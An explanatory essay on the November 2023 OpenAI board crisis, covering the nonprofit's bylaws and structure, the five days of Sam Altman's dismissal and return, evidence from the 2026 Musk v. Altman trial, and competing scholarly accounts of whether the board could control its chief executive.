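# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and nonprofit control over a chief executive

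## OpenAI's structure and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered Altman a job. Late the following Tuesday the directors agreed to take him back, and most of those who had dismissed him left the board.

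The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive was unusual because the directors who fired him ran a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the business. They answered to no shareholders. The founders chose this structure because they thought the technology could be dangerous and did not want investors to have final control over it.

### A charity with a company beneath it

The idea of a small governing group is older than OpenAI. In June 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk a plan for an AI lab. A foundation would own the technology, five people would decide how to use it in doubtful cases, and someone else would run the team. Altman thought that person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk answered "Agree on all". The exchange appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of trial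 exhibits.

By November 2015, in emails that OpenAI later published, Altman had proposed a more detailed plan for a Delaware nonprofit. Its board would consist of himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better.

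The nonprofit was created on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity sent to California's attorney general, contains its certificate of incorporation and first bylaws. The corporation has no shares. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets may privately benefit a director, an officer or anyone else. Its stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which it would seek to open-source "when applicable". OpenAI dropped the open-source wording in 2022, according to the courtroom notes in KTVU's *Live updates*. The version of the certificate among the trial exhibits gives the better-known aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals or surpasses people) "benefits all of humanity".

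The bylaws of January 2016 gave the directors general powers over the organisation, including the power to appoint and remove its officers, but did not include Altman's clause on dangerous releases. If the directors disliked a particular release, they had to rely on those general powers.

Research then turned out to cost more than donors would give. Musk had pledged $1 billion and never came close to paying it, according to OpenAI's court pleading against him (OpenAI, 2025); KTVU puts his contributions at $38 million. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI says Altman, Sutskever and a third founder, Greg Brockman, had refused to give him control or to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Altman's 2026 courtroom testimony that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got a little under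 half of it.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Staff and investors could hold interests in it, but their returns were capped. Microsoft pledged $1 billion around the same time. In 2023 it signed a contract to invest $10 billion more, which also gave it greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

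Investors had been warned. A draft term sheet that Altman emailed to Musk in August 2018, quoted in The Verge, advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The mission would take precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and the company might never make one. The charity's directors would owe fiduciary duties only to the charity, not to the investors.

OpenAI, Inc., the charity, controlled the for-profit business through a wholly owned company called OpenAI GP LLC, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) explains. A holding company pooled the economic interests of staff and investors, while Microsoft had a minority stake in the capped-profit company itself. Fortune (2023), working from a structure chart of late 2022, reported that the charity had full governance rights over the holding company. None of these economic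 interests carried a vote on the charity's board. Microsoft had no board seat, though BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that a backer that large would normally ask for one and get it.

By November 2023 OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees of a private company can sell their interests to investors at a set price. The price implied a value of about $86 billion for the business. On 10 November, a week before the dismissal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still presenting the charity's control as a selling point. He asked at a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company entirely controlled by one human being. The mention of such a company was a dig at Meta, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

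Sources conflict on which directors had a financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune reported that nobody on the board could hold one. Altman did not, and he told Musk in October 2022 that he had no equity and never had. But he also testified that he was the only member of the executive team without equity, which would mean that Brockman and Sutskever, who were both executives and directors, had some. Either the rule was less strict than Fortune reported, or Altman's testimony was imprecise.

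The same documents give the directors a duty to the mission, meaning a legal duty to serve the charity's stated purpose rather than investors' returns. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, goes further and declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, though it is unclear how humanity could enforce it. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the board still governed a nonprofit corporation, so each director owed the corporation the usual duties, including loyalty, which typically requires directors to be free of conflicts of interest. The firm saw no apparent conflict in the decision to dismiss Altman, unless the directors acted mainly to keep their seats.

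OpenAI's directors were unusual in owing their loyalty to the company's mission. In a normal company, directors who put $86 billion at risk would have to explain how this served the shareholders. OpenAI's directors could accept a large loss to investors if they believed in good faith that the mission required it, and the investors had invested on those terms.

### Four signatures

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who was president of the company and chair of the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who, according to Piedmont Exedra, had served since November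 2018. Altman had suggested in 2015 that the person running the team should stay off the governing board, but by 2023 he was doing both.

Under an unusual arrangement in OpenAI's bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only "members". Only members could elect directors, and they could remove a director at any time, with or without cause, so the board decided who sat on it. Members could also act "without a meeting, without prior notice, and without a vote" if enough of them signed a written consent to carry a vote with every member present and voting, which meant four signatures on a board of six.

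Dismissing a chief executive fell under a different rule because it was an act of the board, not the members. The board could remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's employment contract. It could do so at a meeting, for which each director was entitled to notice (at least 48 hours if given by telephone or electronic message), or in writing without a meeting if every director consented. Altman was a director, so while he was on the board, it could not dismiss him by written consent unless he signed too.

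Together, the two rules gave four directors a way to dismiss the chief executive without notifying anyone. Signing as members, they could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board. Under the bylaws, a person who stops being a director stops being a member at the same moment. The remaining four would then be the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. The signed document that later came out at trial fits this sequence, though it does not prove that they took the steps in this order. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed it "unanimously" on 16 November.

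Written consents would also explain how the board could dismiss Altman without Brockman, its chair, knowing about the meeting. Fortune (2023) found this strange because chairs usually decide when and where boards meet. A formal meeting without notice to Brockman could have been challenged, but written consents needed no meeting and probably gave the decision its legal force.

These bylaws date from January 2016, and the members could amend them. They must have done so at least once, because the 2016 version allows no more than seven directors and OpenAI began 2023 with nine. Reporters in November 2023 still took the removal rule from the 2016 version.

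The three directors who left during 2023 were Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive who worked for Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The BBC notes that departing directors in these years often cited conflicts of interest. Zilis texted a friend in February that she had to resign because Musk's own AI effort had become well known. Nobody replaced the three, which left the board with three fewer members.

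| Directors in office | Signatures needed to remove a director | Directors other than Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |

At the start of the year, the four directors who signed in November would have been one signature short and would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to join them. Once any two of those three had left, four signatures were enough. The third departure did not lower the threshold further, and in one respect it made removing Altman harder, because it left only six directors. Altman and Brockman were certain to refuse, so all four of the others had to sign. The three independent directors therefore could not act by written consent without Sutskever, who worked for Altman.

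A bigger board might have protected Altman, but nobody knows how the three directors who had left would have voted. One of them, Zilis, sent him a sympathetic text on the day of the dismissal, but she also told him she had no idea what was going on.

### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. That night one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman to ask him to join a video call the next day, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos*.

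Altman joined the call at about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November from Las Vegas, where he was watching the Grand Prix. He testified that the directors told him he had not been consistently candid and that they would not go into why. He also testified that he warned them not to announce his removal in a blog post because it would throw the company into chaos, and called that "a terrible way to execute it". They told him it was too late to stop. Sutskever then told Brockman the news on a second call. Brockman lost his board seat and his role as chair but could stay on as president.

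OpenAI posted the announcement on its website within the hour. In it, the board cited a "deliberative review process" and said Altman's lack of candour had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, but gave no details. Axios reported that Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before everybody else. Brockman resigned from the company that evening, as did three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

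On Saturday 18 November the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. Microsoft said it was committed to "Mira and their team". Within a day of dismissing Altman, the directors were discussing his return. The press reported that they had agreed in principle to resign and then let a deadline pass. Altman testified that he took calls from board members about coming back, that he was still very angry, and that he was willing to return under other conditions.

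At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained Altman's dismissal or resigned within thirty minutes, according to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

By the end of Sunday 19 November, OpenAI had a third chief executive. Altman and Brockman had gone to its offices that day for talks, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. D'Angelo was looking for a board that his colleagues could accept. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" and that they should prepare a "plan b". The directors then issued a statement defending their decision as "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting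 her name on something, apparently this statement.

The trial exhibits include 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked which way things were going, she replied "Directionally very bad". The directors had explained their reasons to her and did not want him in the meeting. He asked why, in that case, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. She answered that they wanted a new chief executive other than her in place that night. The messages also show that Murati, as interim chief executive, had rehired Altman, and that D'Angelo knew. Field found the messages revealing, but thought they mostly made Murati's own account of herself less clear.

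The new chief executive was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. The technology executives Nat Friedman and Alex Wang had reportedly turned the directors down. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival lab Anthropic, had reportedly also turned them down when they raised a deal that could have merged the two companies. Shear's appointment was decided overnight, so some accounts date it to the 19th and Axios dates it to the 20th. That same night, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit.

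On Monday 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever, who had told Brockman of Altman's dismissal three days earlier, also signed and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. Early that morning Murati had texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. "For real this time?" he asked. She thought so, because Sutskever had signed. Shear said he would open an investigation into how the dismissal had come about.

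The talks continued through Tuesday 21 November. Just after ten that night, OpenAI announced a "deal in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. The board would have Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Some accounts date the announcement to the 22nd because it was already Wednesday in much of the world. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct.

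A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI formally reinstated Altman as chief executive and Brockman as president, and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat on the board. Altman told Axios that day that the new board's "highest priority" was to consider changes to OpenAI's governance, including whether a nonprofit should continue to control it.

### The sources, and Musk v. Altman

For more than two years, the public knew about these events mainly through journalists. Those who covered the week itself relied on leaks and anonymous sources. They reported quickly and were often right about what was happening, but they knew little about why. Two 2025 books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, revisited the episode with longer interviews. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents. All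 of this work relies partly on accounts from people who had taken sides in the dispute.

The richest source is now a lawsuit on a different subject, which Musk filed in federal court in 2024 against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. When the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, he had two main claims. The first was breach of charitable trust, in which he alleged that he had given money to a charity and its leaders had turned it to private gain. The second was unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting. OpenAI answered that Musk's donations came with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit arm himself when he expected to control it, and that he sued only once OpenAI had become a rival to his own AI company, xAI.

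Musk sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, and an order undoing the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In a pre-trial filing, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), Musk had left any injunctions for the judge to consider after a verdict in his favour.

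On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the two-to-three-year time limits on his claims had expired. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and KTVU both reported. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge hinted that he would struggle to win it, because when the time limits expired was a question of fact. Fortune (2026) quotes her saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

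OpenAI's court victory settles little about November 2023. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not reach the allegations. Even a verdict on the allegations would have concerned the charity's assets, and nobody had asked the court to rule on whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

The dismissal still took up a good part of the trial. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman, and the people who had dismissed him for a lack of candour were obvious witnesses. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors testified to a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, and attributed the episode to misunderstandings and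 a breakdown of trust.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, since the witness is named and faces penalties for lying. But the witnesses were describing events at least two years old, several had reputations or fortunes at stake, and the jury saw McCauley and Murati only in excerpts from their video depositions. The lawyers' questions deserve more caution because, as the judge told the jurors, what lawyers say is not fact. For example, Musk's counsel put it to Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", and Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". The texts and signed documents are more reliable because people wrote them during the crisis, before they knew how it would end, and almost certainly without a court case in mind.

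## Three accounts of what the episode showed

Participants and scholars disagree about what the episode showed. Toner and McCauley think they were right to dismiss Altman and that money undid the decision. The directors who replaced them, along with Nadella and Murati, think the dismissal was wrong or badly handled and that bringing Altman back saved OpenAI. Several legal scholars doubt that the board ever had the practical power to remove him, whatever he had done. The first and third accounts are compatible, since the directors could have had good reasons even if no board in their position could have made the dismissal last.

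### A justified removal, undone by money

Six months after leaving the board, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (*AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, 2024). McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, and both had hoped that OpenAI's structure would become a model for other AI companies. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They thought the experiment in self-governance had been worth trying but had failed, and that governments should start to regulate.

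The former board members stood by Altman's dismissal. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they argued that OpenAI's directors had to supervise it independently and keep it working in the public interest. They also saw Altman's later return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs.

They treat OpenAI as the most favourable case, reasoning that if the profit motive could override a charity that controlled the whole business, it would override weaker arrangements too. That is a lot to conclude from one company, and OpenAI may not have been that case. Its chief executive sat on the board that supervised him, and its staff were about to sell equity through the tender offer. Another company could put a charity in control and avoid both problems.

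McCauley's video testimony, played to the jury in May 2026, concerned information as much as money. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. Toner had been blunter in a podcast two years earlier, saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright to the board (Fortune, 2024).

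If that is right, the directors had a reason to act even if none of OpenAI's models was dangerous. They had to judge a technology they thought could become dangerous, and they couldn't do that job if they couldn't believe the chief executive, because they relied on him for much of what they knew about the technology.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the jury a legal version of this argument. He testified that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers rather than manage it themselves. Choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important responsibilities, he said, and they may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not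 accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman did this.

Three specialists in nonprofit and tax law reached a similar view soon after the crisis. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) wrote that the directors seemed worried that they were less and less able to supervise Altman. If so, the three wrote, the directors had acted responsibly, because their legal duty included checking whether he was running the company for its charitable purposes. The specialists thought the staff's letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to profit from the company's valuation.

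### Whether letting OpenAI die could serve the mission

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the directors could not have a duty to let it die. One director answered that the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a working paper by two Harvard legal scholars, quotes the exchange from press reports without naming the director. In his October 2025 deposition for Musk v. Altman, Sutskever recalled that Toner had said something to this effect at a meeting with the executive team, and he thought she had put it even more directly.

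The directors ran a charity, and the company was a means to the charity's purpose, so the remark sounds less reckless than it would if their job had been to keep a business going. If they believed they could no longer supervise the company, and that an unsupervised OpenAI was worse for humanity than no OpenAI, their legal duty favoured letting it fail. There is also a tactical argument for being willing to let it fail. If a board will never let its company collapse, anyone who can credibly threaten to cause a collapse can overrule the board.

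Sutskever accepted part of this. He testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. According to Fortune (2026), he said at the trial that he had signed the staff's letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. So he and Toner may have agreed on the principle, but they disagreed about whether the situation was bad enough for it to apply.

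Whether preserving OpenAI served its mission also depends on what would have replaced it. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and most of the staff were threatening to follow them. If they had gone, many of the same people would have built similar systems for a company with ordinary shareholders and no controlling charity. The charity would have lost most of its influence over the technology and might not have slowed it at all. This is probably the best argument that preserving OpenAI served the mission, and it holds even if Altman deserved to go.

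Sutskever testified that over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. He said that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. A merger would have ended OpenAI's independence, and it would have kept OpenAI's work from going to Microsoft only if the staff had agreed to stay.

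The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the directors showed good faith by not letting the company collapse. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he argues that they saw no safety problem serious enough to justify ending OpenAI, so they restored Altman and gave up their own seats once nearly all the employees threatened to leave. This explanation fits their behaviour better than the idea that they wanted to destroy the company, and it also means that the employees' threat worked.

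### A mistake, rightly reversed

Within days, Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist, rejecting the former directors Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. A reader quoted the reply at length in a comment on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024), a blog post about the dispute. Taylor and Summers wrote that their first step on joining the board had been to commission an outside review, and that both women had given it ample input. The review found that worries about safety, security or how fast OpenAI was developing its technology had not driven the old board's decision, and neither had the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor and Summers also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They regretted that Toner kept revisiting matters the review had examined.

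They also played down her complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, writing that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The Star reports that OpenAI's board agreed with her that AI needs regulation.

Much of this reply doesn't address the former directors' main charge, that Altman had misled the board. The review's list of things that did not cause the dismissal leaves out honesty towards the board. Mowshowitz made this point about an earlier statement by Taylor that relied on the same finding. Altman's openness with the new directors is also weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, since a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal over candour has good reason to be open with the next board. But Taylor and Summers had seen the results of a long inquiry and still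 wanted Altman to run the company, and Toner and McCauley had not published evidence of an outright lie.

Another view is that the directors meant well but got it wrong. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, took this position in a comment that Mowshowitz summarises. Achiam thought Altman's conduct was not serious enough to justify dismissal, but that this was not obvious at the time and the decision was not so unreasonable. He argued that even if dismissal had been right, the directors then owed a clear and convincing explanation to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, including people outside the company.

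Nadella's main complaint was that the board never gave a clear reason for the dismissal. He told the jury in May 2026 that the handling of it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News. He had asked board members for specifics and got no clear answers. He suspected there might have been "some jealousies", and he feared that employees would leave en masse. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* records his testimony that the phrase "not consistently candid" "just didn't sort of suffice" as a reason for removing the chief executive of a company that Microsoft had invested in and worked with so closely, and that he wanted to know what the incidents were.

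Nadella had an obvious interest, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and a defendant in the case. The directors had no legal duty to explain themselves to him. But his company supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and they needed him at least not to work against them. Sutskever, one of the four who signed the dismissal, has since come close to agreeing with Nadella about how they handled it. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

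Murati is in some ways a more persuasive witness for this side, because she had serious complaints about Altman herself. She still testified that his dismissal had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". In June 2026 she told Bloomberg's Tech conference that the company would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* instead reports her as saying that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her own involvement. She had worked to bring Altman back, so she may have meant much the same thing both times. She also said that AI governance should not depend on any one person and should rest on structure and transparency rather than character, which suggests that she did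 not approve of OpenAI needing Altman to survive.

Altman gave the jury his own version of the argument that saving OpenAI served the mission. He said he could have had a much easier life at Microsoft but went back because he cared about the mission and the people. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he thought it was the last chance to create an AI lab with OpenAI's mission and structure.

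Fried and Reiter make a harsher case against the directors. They call them "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning directors who choose their own successors, answer to nobody and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who would protect the company's social mission. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence, because they thought sales there were inconsistent with that mission. The announcement hurt investors by setting off counter-boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever securities by several American states. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel in perpetuity, the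 opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think it happened again at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors. Afterwards Altman was still in charge, most of the directors had gone, and the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that any of this would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk.

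The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and Murati had helped to bring Altman back. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have had reasons other than safety for dismissing him. In their acknowledgements, they thank Summers, who had helped to replace those directors, for comments, and disclose that Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the paper's account of the OpenAI crisis relies mostly on press reports and does not use the 2026 trial testimony.

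### Legal power without practical power

In June 2023 Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the crisis, Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, asked Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, about this remark. Ord replied, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

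Altman made a similar point in a 2024 podcast, saying that the board had had "the legal ability to fire me" but that in practice it "didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure". Musk's lawyer Steven Molo played the clip to the jury while challenging OpenAI's claim that the nonprofit controls the business. Luciano-Adams reports that when OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Altman again, Altman clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

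The answer in court is correct about who took the formal decisions. No court or investor reversed the dismissal, and Taylor and Summers say that the former board asked them to serve. But the remark on the podcast was about what the board could do in practice. The directors were still free to refuse and let the staff leave. However, a board that dismisses a chief executive normally intends the company to continue without him, and the directors apparently could not keep OpenAI running without Altman.

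The best-known scholarly version of this view, Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), appeared in the Harvard Business Review within weeks of the crisis and drew five lessons from it. One was that a company that takes its social purpose seriously must limit the power of both investors and executives. Another was that even creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. Tallarita called this "amoral drift", a term he borrowed from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, and wrote that no corporate planner had yet found a watertight way to prevent it (quoted in Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

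Matteo Gatti, reviewing the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains how the drift works. Investors in OpenAI had no formal say in how it was run, but an AI company's value lies largely in its people and what they know, and people can leave. By hiring Altman and his colleagues, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders, and then used the same talent without a charity's restrictions. Better drafting would not solve this, because a company that actually bound itself to give up profit would find it harder to raise money than rivals that left the question vague, and developing AI takes a great deal of money.

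Tallarita also argued that independence is not enough, because having no financial stake removes directors' reason to favour profit without giving them a reason to work hard for the mission. He suggested incentives tied to social goals and outside scrutiny of directors' decisions. He doubted that even a board with full control of its company could simply switch off an AI system that had become uncontrollable, and he wanted governments to take over from boards, using legal controls like those for nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. Toner and McCauley also called for regulation, but Tallarita's argument doesn't depend on whether Altman misled anyone.

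Other scholars have since made similar arguments. A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, which Fried and Reiter cite, calls employees who are paid in equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir describe the influence of public-interest directors at companies like OpenAI as "largely symbolic". Gadinis (2026) wrote in slides for a law class that the nonprofit board of a capped-profit company keeps formal control "until investors overwhelm it". OpenAI's history made this more likely. In 2019 it moved all the nonprofit's employees to its new capped-profit business, so by 2023 the charity depended on the work of people employed by the business, many of whom had a financial interest in it.

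Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz supported the directors' right to act and thought the legal structure clearly put the charity in control. But they warned that even the most careful structure is useless unless the directors carry out their duties, and that protecting the charity against such strong financial incentives would be "a heroic task". The law still gave some protection, because the charity's existing assets had to stay devoted to charitable purposes whatever a new board decided, and changing those purposes would normally mean notifying regulators. The three doubted that state and federal regulators had the money to do much to enforce these rules.

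Fried and Reiter think this line of criticism covers only half the problem. Scholars usually worry that mission guardians will give in to investors and do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's guardians did too much. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls the board's power symbolic, since directors with only symbolic power could not have brought a company worth tens of billions of dollars so close to collapse in a weekend. Still, being able to do enormous damage to OpenAI did not mean the directors could run it as they wanted.

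Fried and Reiter's preferred comparison is Anthropic, which also has mission guardians but lets a large enough majority of its stockholders remove them. They admit that this protects investors partly by making the guardians less able to pursue the mission. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* starts from the same lack of accountability but calls for corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests, rather than more power for investors. In its view, it was alarming that everyone should be at the mercy of four directors who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms.

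### Where the accounts part

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk to investors a charity's directors should accept, and partly about facts.

The most basic question is whether Altman misled the board, and how seriously. Toner and McCauley's case depends on his having done so. Taylor and Summers do not fully answer the question, and Tallarita's argument does not require an answer.

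What the directors knew when they acted also matters. They told Nadella of no specific incidents. They may have had little firm evidence, or they may have had plenty and decided not to share it. Those would be very different failings. McCauley's testimony raises a further difficulty, because directors who depend on a chief executive for information may struggle to prove that he is misleading them.

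More than 700 employees signed the letter. Toner and McCauley blame profit incentives, and the planned tender offer gave many of the staff a lot to lose. But employees could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, because nobody had given them a good reason for his dismissal, or because they thought OpenAI was about to collapse and wanted somewhere to go. If money was not their main reason, the former directors' conclusion about self-governance loses much of its support.

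Microsoft's role is also disputed. Nadella presented the job offers as a way to keep the team together and protect Microsoft's customers. Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a "coup". Tallarita's argument depends less on Nadella's motives than on whether the offer was real and whether most of the staff could have moved.

It is hard to know whether a better-prepared board could have removed Altman and kept the company together. If a clear explanation and a few days' work with Microsoft and the senior staff would have been enough, the board had real power and wasted it, much as Nadella and Achiam suggest. If the staff and Microsoft would have forced Altman's return anyway, Tallarita is right that the structure was the weakness, and more experienced directors would also have failed.

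## Whether "not consistently candid" was true

In their announcement, the directors accused Altman only of a lack of candour with the board. The evidence that has come out since covers what he told both directors and executives, and some of the best of it concerns the executives. Misleading staff is a different charge from the one the board announced, though it gives directors good reason to wonder whether a chief executive is misleading them too.

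McCauley has given the fullest list of incidents. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published an extract from her deposition in which she agreed that each of six incidents a lawyer put to her had added to the directors' concerns. Altman had not told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had said that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and he had kept quiet about a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped the same review. He had misreported legal advice about a later version, GPT-4 Turbo. He had misquoted McCauley on whether Toner should leave the board, and he had been slow to add an AI safety expert to the board.

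Toner gave the jury a broader explanation. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour, and his resistance to oversight. An explanation like this is hard to rebut because a good answer about one incident doesn't address the others, but it is still only as convincing as the incidents that support it.

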